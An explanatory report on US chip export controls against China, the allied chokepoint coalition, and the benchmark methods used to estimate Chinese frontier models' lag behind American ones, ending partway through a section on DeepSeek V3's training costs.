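# Chinese frontier AI models trained under chip restrictions, and whether a coalition can exclude China

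## The chip restrictions on China and what a coalition hopes to gain from them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips used to train advanced AI models and the machines used to make those chips. The Netherlands and Japan have tightened their own rules on chipmaking machines to match. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have still kept releasing models that trail the best American ones by months. They trained these models on weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, on stockpiled chips, on computers rented abroad, allegedly on smuggled hardware, and increasingly on Chinese chips.

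The frontier consists of the most capable AI models in the world at a given date. China's lag is the time between an American model first reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. Companies don't release all their models, so most comparisons cover only released ones.

### Why training takes so many chips

A model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In pre-training, the long first stage, a developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and keeps adjusting the parameters so that it predicts the next token a little better. Engineers count the computing power this takes, or compute, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about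 four more when the training program works out the correction. That gives the usual estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the best-known AI chip of the period, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and a large cluster might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 2,000 H100s would need 52 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 H100s three months. In January 2025 the US government chose 10²⁶ as the threshold above which it would control exports of a closed model's weights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). These estimates cover only the final training run. Developers also use compute for trial runs, failed runs and generating training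 data.

"Active" parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. In a design called mixture of experts, the developer splits much of the network into many blocks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. A model with a trillion parameters in total and 40 billion active needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of 40 billion, but all trillion must be held in memory. At one byte per parameter, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so just running the model takes at least 13 chips that constantly pass data to one another. According to Kumar and Sahu's *From Chips to LLMs*, chips in a large model spend up to half their time on communication. The speed of the links between chips therefore matters nearly as much as the speed of the chips.

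Post-training then shapes the model for particular tasks. Much of it now works by trial and error: the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model towards the attempts that scored well. Most of the computation goes into writing the attempts, which is inference, the same process as answering a user. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a third of the training figure, but a company with a hundred million users runs it continuously. The model also writes one token at a time and has to fetch its active parameters from memory at each step, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. Chipmakers therefore place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor.

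A chip can thus be poor for pre-training and good for serving users, and Nvidia later built exactly such a chip for China.

### Who holds the chokepoints

Advanced AI chips pass through several chokepoints, which are steps in the supply chain that only a few firms or states control. The American company Nvidia designs the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. No other company makes anything equal to ASML's most advanced systems, which have been off limits to China since 2019 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron supply machines for coating, etching and cleaning the silicon.

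No single government controls every part of the chip supply chain, but American export law applies beyond American territory. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. It used the rule against the Chinese company Huawei in 2020, applied it to advanced computing in 2022 and extended it to more chipmaking tools in December 2024. The 2024 extension exempts countries that align their own policies, so an ally could keep its firms out of American jurisdiction by adopting similar controls.

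Japan and the Netherlands negotiated terms with Washington and aligned their rules on chipmaking equipment with American ones from 2023. The December 2024 rule covered South Korean companies' operations in China, and in September 2025 Washington withdrew the blanket permission under which Samsung and SK Hynix had imported American tools for their Chinese factories. So the chokepoint coalition, the group of states that jointly deny chips or tools to an outsider, has a small core that negotiated its terms and some members, such as South Korea, that joined under pressure.

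Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, is a much larger group. The ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signers in December 2025 (the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel) and counts 25 signatories by August 2026. A tally of individual signatures gives slightly more, 26 states and the European Union. The states that joined later are Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India, Sweden, Finland, the Philippines, Norway, the Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy, Kazakhstan and six Latin American countries. Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, has not signed but attended the June 2026 summit, as reported in TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026).

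Signing commits a government to rather little. The founding declaration is non-binding. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, against the unauthorised transfer of sensitive technology. It sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (Radar Digital, 2026). The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, 2026). The Netherlands was not among them, and lithography controls cannot work without the Dutch company ASML.

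The Dutch are reluctant because American proposals to tighten export controls threaten ASML's sales in China. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill, introduced on 2 April 2026, that would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and bring allies, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, up to the same standard. In June the Dutch trade minister went to Washington mainly to oppose one such bill, the MATCH Act, which would let the United States stop ASML from selling and servicing its less advanced machines in China. Those machines account for about a fifth of the revenue ASML expects this year. He signed Pax Silica on the same trip, and Gore-Langton sees the signature as part of the lobbying, because a reliable partner can argue that its existing restrictions are enough.

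### What Washington wants from denial

American officials have given several aims for the chip restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service, they intended to sustain the American lead in chips, computing and AI, and to slow China's development of competing capabilities, including military and intelligence ones. Officials also wanted to slow China's progress toward a self-sufficient chip industry. None of these aims requires preventing China from ever building a given model. A one-year lead might satisfy an official worried about weapons but not one who hoped to prevent a technology from spreading at all, so this report discusses a coalition's aims separately later.

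McGuire (2025), who worked on these policies at the White House and the State Department, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were critical to keeping American leadership in AI. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the think tank CSIS, finds that the controls have made limited progress in constraining China's AI and high-end chips and have clearly accelerated Beijing's drive to make its own. Others favor selling chips to China, arguing that Chinese developers who build on American chips stay dependent on American firms and that the revenue stays in America. This argument has carried more weight in Washington since the summer of 2025.

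### The restrictions from 2022 to 2025

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, began requiring a licence to export the A100, the H100 and advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of the same chips with slower chip-to-chip links. The A800's link speed was 400 gigabytes a second, down from 600 in the A100. The arithmetic speed that matters for pre-training was almost unchanged, and Nvidia could legally sell both chips to China for about a year.

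BIS closed that opening in October 2023. It switched to total processing performance, which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and added a second test for performance relative to a chip's area. The A800 and H800 exceeded the new limits. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a total processing performance of about 2,400, roughly 15 per cent of the H100's 15,800, but its memory is faster. A pre-training run would need six or seven times as many H20s as H100s, but the H20 works well for serving a finished model.

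In December 2024 BIS imposed controls on exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China. It also added 140 companies and other bodies to its Entity List, which lists those that need a licence to buy controlled goods. The memory rule was aimed more at Chinese chip designers than at Nvidia's customers, since some experts think a shortage of this memory is the tightest limit on how many AI chips Huawei can produce.

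The broader AI Diffusion Rule followed in January 2025. It would have sorted countries into three tiers, let close partners buy chips freely, capped purchases by most other countries, and restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres owned by others. The Trump administration withdrew it in May. This left remote access, the use of restricted chips over a network without importing them, largely open until a November 2026 rule.

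Washington then required a licence for the H20 in the spring of 2025. (The Congressional Research Service dates the control to May, but cites an Nvidia filing from April.) But by August BIS was approving sales again, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. China's internet regulator then raised security concerns about the H20, and in September it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

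| Nvidia chip | Legal status for sale to China |
|---|---|
| A100, H100 | Licence required from October 2022, normally refused; case-by-case review from January 2026 if still on sale in the United States |
| A800, H800 | Legal from their launch after October 2022 until the rule of October 2023 |
| H20 | Legal from late 2023; licence required from spring 2025; American licences from summer 2025, with Chinese official objections |
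| RTX Pro 6000D | Effectively blacklisted by China in September 2025 |
| H200 | Normally refused until the end of 2025; case-by-case American review from January 2026; Chinese block from January 2026, then limited import licences from summer 2026 |
| B200 and comparable newer chips | Normally refused; too powerful for the January 2026 rule |

The restrictions never cut China off completely in these years. The Entity List covers only the companies it names, and in September 2025 it still did not include ChangXin Memory Technologies, the company leading Chinese work on high-bandwidth memory, which could therefore buy American tools. BIS takes time to write its rules and has sometimes let sales continue for a period after they took effect, so buyers could stock up before sales stopped. Terms that Chinese antitrust officials set in 2020 also require Nvidia to let customers in China buy a year's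 supply at once. Chips were smuggled in as well. Kumar and Sahu report that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two associates with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China.

China also controls supplies that other countries depend on. It has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. In July 2025, the US dropped a new licence requirement for chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnet exports to American firms.

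### The H200

The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in return for a payment to the US government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) recounts. This was a far larger concession than the previous summer's, because the H200 is more than six times as powerful as the H20 by the October 2023 measure. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

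The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 in total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second in memory bandwidth. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and that total shipments of a product to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received. A laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

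The Chinese government did not want the chips, at least not yet. That same month, Chinese customs officers were told to block the H200, according to Reuters sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims*. Officials also told companies not to buy it unless necessary. On 22 April the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China. By mid-May about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had American approval but still no chips, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). On the American side, Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

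Beijing partly relented in July. Analysts Feng consulted for *Game-changer?* (2026) thought it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming at self-sufficiency. On 14 July Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, and a few other firms expected similar shipments, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company and says most of them must stay outside mainland China. Kumar and Sahu put the allowance at 75,000.

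Ten thousand H200s are useful, but they would need more than nine months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Kumar and Sahu call the whole concession marginal compared with American spending, which seems right for the deliveries known by August but wrong for the licences. The licences covered ten buyers at 75,000 chips each, or 750,000 in total, compared with the 1.3 million that Meta had at the end of 2025. Full use of them would have changed China's position considerably, but Nvidia does not appear to count on those sales. It earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter it reported in November 2026, and its forecast for the next quarter assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

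The episode makes the Chinese models of 2026 harder to interpret, because the Chinese government itself kept the H200 from Chinese labs for part of that year. The coalition therefore caused only part of the shortage. Beijing's conduct is also mixed evidence of how much Chinese companies need the chips. It turned them away for six months, so it presumably thought its companies could manage without them. When it then let some in to relieve a training bottleneck, it had presumably found that the companies were managing badly.

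### Three hypotheses

Denying a state chips might keep it off the frontier (exclusion), only slow it down (delay), or make little difference (no effect).

Whether chip restrictions exclude China or only delay it depends on how fast each side's compute grows. Suppose the leading American labs quadruple their training compute every year, and capability depends on compute alone. If Chinese labs have a quarter as much compute but increase it just as fast, they stay one year behind. If their compute only doubles each year, the lag grows by six months every year. These numbers are not a forecast, because real labs also learn to train better models with the same compute, and followers can copy. A steadily growing lag would suggest exclusion, particularly if the newest Chinese models fell further behind as stocks of Nvidia chips aged. A lag that stayed roughly level, or that grew some time after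 a rule tightened and shrank when chips got through, would suggest delay.

The no-effect hypothesis holds that Chinese labs would trail by about as much without any restrictions, because they started later, have less money, or build on work others have already done. If so, the lag should not change when the rules do, and labs with plenty of restricted chips should do no better than labs without them. Kumar and Sahu offer some support for this hypothesis. They argue that the gap in chips has grown while the gap in models has shrunk, and cite a Stanford estimate that the best American model's advantage in performance fell from over 30 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 per cent in March 2026. However, scores bunch together as models approach the top of any test, so the gap in points can shrink even if the lag in months stays the same.

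A short, stable lag is hard to interpret because it would be expected whether the restrictions delay Chinese labs or have no effect. Distinguishing the two requires evidence about what the same labs would have done with more chips, such as what their engineers say held them back, what they postponed, and how they behaved when supply changed. A strong model trained on legally bought H800s is evidence about how BIS wrote its first rule, but it reveals very little about how Chinese labs would manage without Nvidia. Chips also last for years, so a company that stocked up in 2023 could still be training on them well after legal sales ended. The closest test of full denial is a model trained entirely on Chinese chips, though even those may contain foreign memory or be made with foreign equipment.

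## How far behind the best Chinese models are

DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026, and analysts have since put it two to eight months behind the American frontier. Their estimates differ because they chose different tests and converted the scores into months differently.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. To estimate a lag, an analyst combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and looks for the date when an American model first reached that score. An exact match is rare because companies release models only every few weeks or months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scores 157.3 on an index from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, scores 156.2, and its GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, scores 158.6. The American frontier passed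 K3's score between those two dates, so K3 was between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind.

Some analysts report only one end of such a bracket. Others fit a line through each country's best models and measure the gap between the lines, which reduces the effect of chance differences in release dates but can hide a sudden change of pace. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) puts the lines 6.1 months apart for K3.

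These figures all measure how long ago American models were at the level of the best Chinese model now. China could take longer than that to reach today's American level. Anthropic gave selected users access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it around March 2027, eleven months later, although K3 was only about five months behind by the first measure. Such projections depend heavily on the growth rates the analyst assumes.

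### CAISI's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests AI models for the US government. It belongs to NIST, the standards agency of the Commerce Department. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each problem has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the problem with probability

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI fits the models' abilities and the problems' difficulties to all the results at once. In its model, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), where θ is ability and δ is difficulty, so a given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every problem. On the scale CAISI publishes, a 200-point advantage triples the odds.

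V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1260. At 200 points for each tripling of the odds, the 460-point gap means V4 Pro's odds of solving a given problem were about a twelfth of GPT-5.5's. (CAISI later described the scale as 400 points for a tenfold change, which would make them about a fourteenth.) On a problem that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. CAISI's estimate of a lag of about eight months comes from the older American model most similar to V4 Pro, which was GPT-5, from August 2025.

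DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI found something similar on well-known public tests. V4 scored 90 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91 for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus on all three sets of competition mathematics. But V4 did much worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. V4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 respectively scored 44, 60 and 78 per cent on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting a program in another programming language; 46, 63 and 79 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2; and 32, 46 and 71 per cent on a set of hacking challenges.

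CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, so it can't have picked them to make V4 look bad. Its weighting is easier to criticise. The five fields counted equally, as did the tests within each field. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had one test each for V4, so the hacking challenges and the ARC puzzles each made up a fifth of the assessment. PortBench, one of two software tests, made up another tenth. These were V4's three worst tests, and together they accounted for about half of the assessment. CAISI had developed two of the three itself, had not yet published a full description of PortBench, and had estimated V4's hacking score from only part of the challenges. Outsiders can't easily check a private test, although keeping it private also keeps its problems out of training data. CAISI is also part of the same department as the bureau that writes the chip rules, which is another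 reason to want an independent assessment.

CAISI tested earlier Chinese models but did not give a lag in months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes DeepSeek's 2025 models as behind American ones in performance, cost and security. In December 2025, CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi's scores show how much a lag can vary by subject. It scored 93 per cent on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5, which was three months older. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software faults, it scored 56 per cent, compared with 55 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 67 for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older than Kimi.

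In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* put the model level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months before GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of at most two months.

CAISI used different tests in May and July, so its results don't show that China gained two months on the United States. By July it had dropped the ARC puzzles, on which V4 had done badly, and added a new hacking test. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two percentage points of each other on most of the tests that both took. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on the older hacking challenges, scoring 39 per cent to V4's 32. It also came out almost two months after V4, so it might have been at least as far behind on the May tests.

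### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI is a private research group, and its index draws on many benchmarks run by different people. The formula resembles CAISI's but has an extra term for each benchmark:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The slope measures how sharply a benchmark separates models of similar ability. The scale is defined by fixing the scores of two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

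From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four months to 14, with the longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4, released in March 2023. The American frontier had hardly moved during that year. The best American model of February 2024, Claude 3 Opus, scored only 0.3 points above GPT-4, so a Chinese lab could trail by a point or two and be more than a year behind. Progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, so a two-point gap now corresponds to less than two months.

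The index scores of September 2026 give these brackets:

| Chinese model | Released | Score | American frontier models just below and just above | Lag at release, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini | 3.4 to 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
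| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 5.7 to 7.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 to 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 to 8.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

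(Epoch AI's minimum of four months comes from an earlier version of the scores, so it doesn't match the lower figure for R1.)

CAISI's result for V4 Pro needed independent confirmation, and Epoch AI's supports it. Epoch also places V4 Pro just below GPT-5, with a lag of at least eight and a half months. But two other Chinese models from the same month, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, scored higher, so the V4 Pro result overstates how far behind China as a whole was.

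The brackets are less precise than they look, because Epoch AI's margin of error for K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. K3 would be about seven months behind at the bottom of that range and about three months behind at the top.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the best American ones closed, so this comes close to comparing the two countries. It found that the open models trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and late May 2026. Those two figures are inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

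Most of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. To get four months, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day of the period and repeatedly drew new random samples from the benchmark results to see how far the scores might move by chance. It counted the open model as level with an older closed model if the open model won in at least 5 per cent of these samples, so an open model that is probably a little worse can pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

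The lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Epoch AI counts from the last day on which the leading American model was no better than the Chinese or open one, which can be much later than the day an American model first reached that level. On 1 April 2026 the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, at 149.4. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5 Pro had reached 150.3 in October. But the rule behind the seven-month average treats models within one point of each other as level, so the Americans only moved ahead with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. That makes the lag 4.4 months, compared with 7.8 if counted from GPT-5. If lag means the time since an American model first reached a level, the seven months implied by the 8-point gap are the better estimate for early 2026.

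### Why leaderboards show a smaller gap

The shortest lags come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. At the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 led the index with 60 points, while Kimi K2.6 had 54 and V4 Pro had 52 (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, matches each open model to the earliest closed model with the same score on this index. By that method, V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

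The same method puts V4 8.5 months behind on Epoch AI's index. For DeepSeek V3, the Artificial Analysis index gives the larger lag, at 9.8 months compared with 3.4 on Epoch AI's. So between V3 and V4, DeepSeek's lag shrank by more than seven months on the Artificial Analysis index but grew by about five on Epoch AI's.

The content of the tests explains part of this. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions with software tools, make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01. The newsletter Interconnects expects open models to stay close in coding in particular, because there is so much public code to train on and a program can check the answers. It also suspects that the index somewhat misrepresents the frontier, since an average can hide one very large gap. scaling01 puts K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on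 this index and treats the result as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability, which seems fair. The shorter lag may matter more to a company choosing a coding assistant, but it is a poor guide to Chinese labs' overall progress.

According to yaroslavvb, the lag on this index peaked around DeepSeek V3 and later shrank to 2 to 3.5 months. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the same index to predict when an open model would reach the frontier.

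Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent for March 2026, measured as a difference between leaderboard scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3 per cent.

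Converting any of these percentages into a time lag requires knowing how fast the frontier rises on the same scale. The percentages also depend on where the scale starts. Epoch AI's 8-point gap is about 5 per cent of the leading American score. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the lags wouldn't change, but the same 8 points would be about 14 per cent of the leading score.

Under CAISI's formula, even models of very different ability get similar scores near the top of a test. In CAISI's comparison, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem are 12.5 times V4's. On problems that GPT-5.5 solves 80 per cent of the time, V4 would succeed 24 per cent of the time, a difference of 56 points. On problems that GPT-5.5 solves 99.9 per cent of the time, V4 would succeed 98.8 per cent of the time, a difference of about one point.

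### Cybersecurity and other narrow tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the lag for hacking alone, because defenders can use the time before an open model catches up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model seven months older that had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

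AISI's internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the gap seems to have narrowed. But AISI warns that open models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well below the best American models but gave no lag in months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index.

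The same list includes a less serious test, in which models reason about photographs of people assembling IKEA furniture. Open models were about seven months behind on it in September. That result deserves some weight because developers are unlikely to have trained their models for this test.

### What the estimates leave out

Companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 estimates that it would score about 161 on Epoch AI's index. The first model on general sale at that level, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out on 23 April, so the best American models inside the labs reached that level about two months before the public ones. Chinese labs also finish their models before releasing them, so only the difference between the American and Chinese delays should be added to the lag measured from public releases. scaling01 thinks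 that longer safety testing in America might add a month.

The effect on any one lag can be small. Counting Mythos Preview from February makes the date American models reached K3's level only nine days earlier, because GPT-5.4 Pro passed that level in early March. Estimates of when China will reach the current frontier change more, since the models still inside American labs may be well ahead of any that outsiders have tested.

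Developers can also train models to do well on particular public benchmarks, which makes lags estimated from public scores too short. Epoch AI finds that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers push harder to raise public scores. GLM-5.2's results in CAISI's tests fit that explanation. The model was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 36 behind on the private PortBench. The two tests involve different work, so training for the public one may not explain the whole difference.

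Other errors make the lag look too long. A model often does better when testers learn how to get the most out of it, but outside testers spend little time doing this with open models. AISI made no special effort to do so and says it probably underestimated open models slightly. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. For the American models, CAISI switched off the separate safety systems that can block an answer. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it compares GLM-5.2 with versions of the American models that ordinary customers can't use.

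### The likely range, and whether it has grown

| Date | Source | Comparison | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | Day by day; within one point counts as level | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4 Pro | Nearest older American model, five fields | About 8 months |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Day by day, with generous matching | 4 months; 6 with strict matching |
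| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | Earliest closed model with the same score | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Nearest older American model, changed tests | 6 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber only | Nearest older closed model | 4 to 7 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | K3 on Epoch AI's index | Bracket between two American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
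| July 2026 | scaling01 | K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | Bracket between two American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber only | Date when closed models had the same score | 6 to 7 months |

For released models, four to eight months is a defensible estimate of China's lag in 2026, and six is a reasonable single figure. This range gives more weight to CAISI and Epoch AI than to the Artificial Analysis index, in which coding and agent tasks count heavily. Using that index instead would put the gap between one and three and a half months. Counting unreleased models would probably add a month or two.

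The lag has grown and shrunk since the restrictions began. It was longest in early 2024, when the best American models were barely improving, and shortest around R1's release in January 2025. On Epoch AI's index, it then grew to about seven months by November 2025 and shrank to about five with K3. According to Epoch AI, open models were three months, or 7 points, behind on average up to October 2025, compared with four months, or 8 points, in early 2026. That change is small, since the margin of error on the 8 points runs from 7 to 11.

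Some observers expect the lag to grow. On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. That would be longer than the lag of China's best model at any point in 2026, but shorter than the 14-month lag of 2024.

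## DeepSeek V3 and R1, trained on a weakened Nvidia chip

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, came from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that financed it. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. China's lag was then at its shortest, and the two models started an argument over whether the chip restrictions had failed. DeepSeek trained both on the H800, the chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with the October 2022 rule. It published unusually detailed papers about the work, so outsiders can check much of the argument.

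### What V3 cost

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 H800s. The usual estimate gives

training compute ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for controlling model weights.

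The best-documented American model of the time is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. It is a dense model, meaning that all its parameters are active for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a later hardware paper by DeepSeek's engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), puts V3 at about 250 billion operations per token and Meta's model at 2,448 billion. Meta also used slightly more text, so its training run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times V3's total. Part of that difference comes from Meta's decision to build a very large dense model, which requires a lot of computation per token. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not publish the figures needed for the same comparison.

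Pre-training V3 took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

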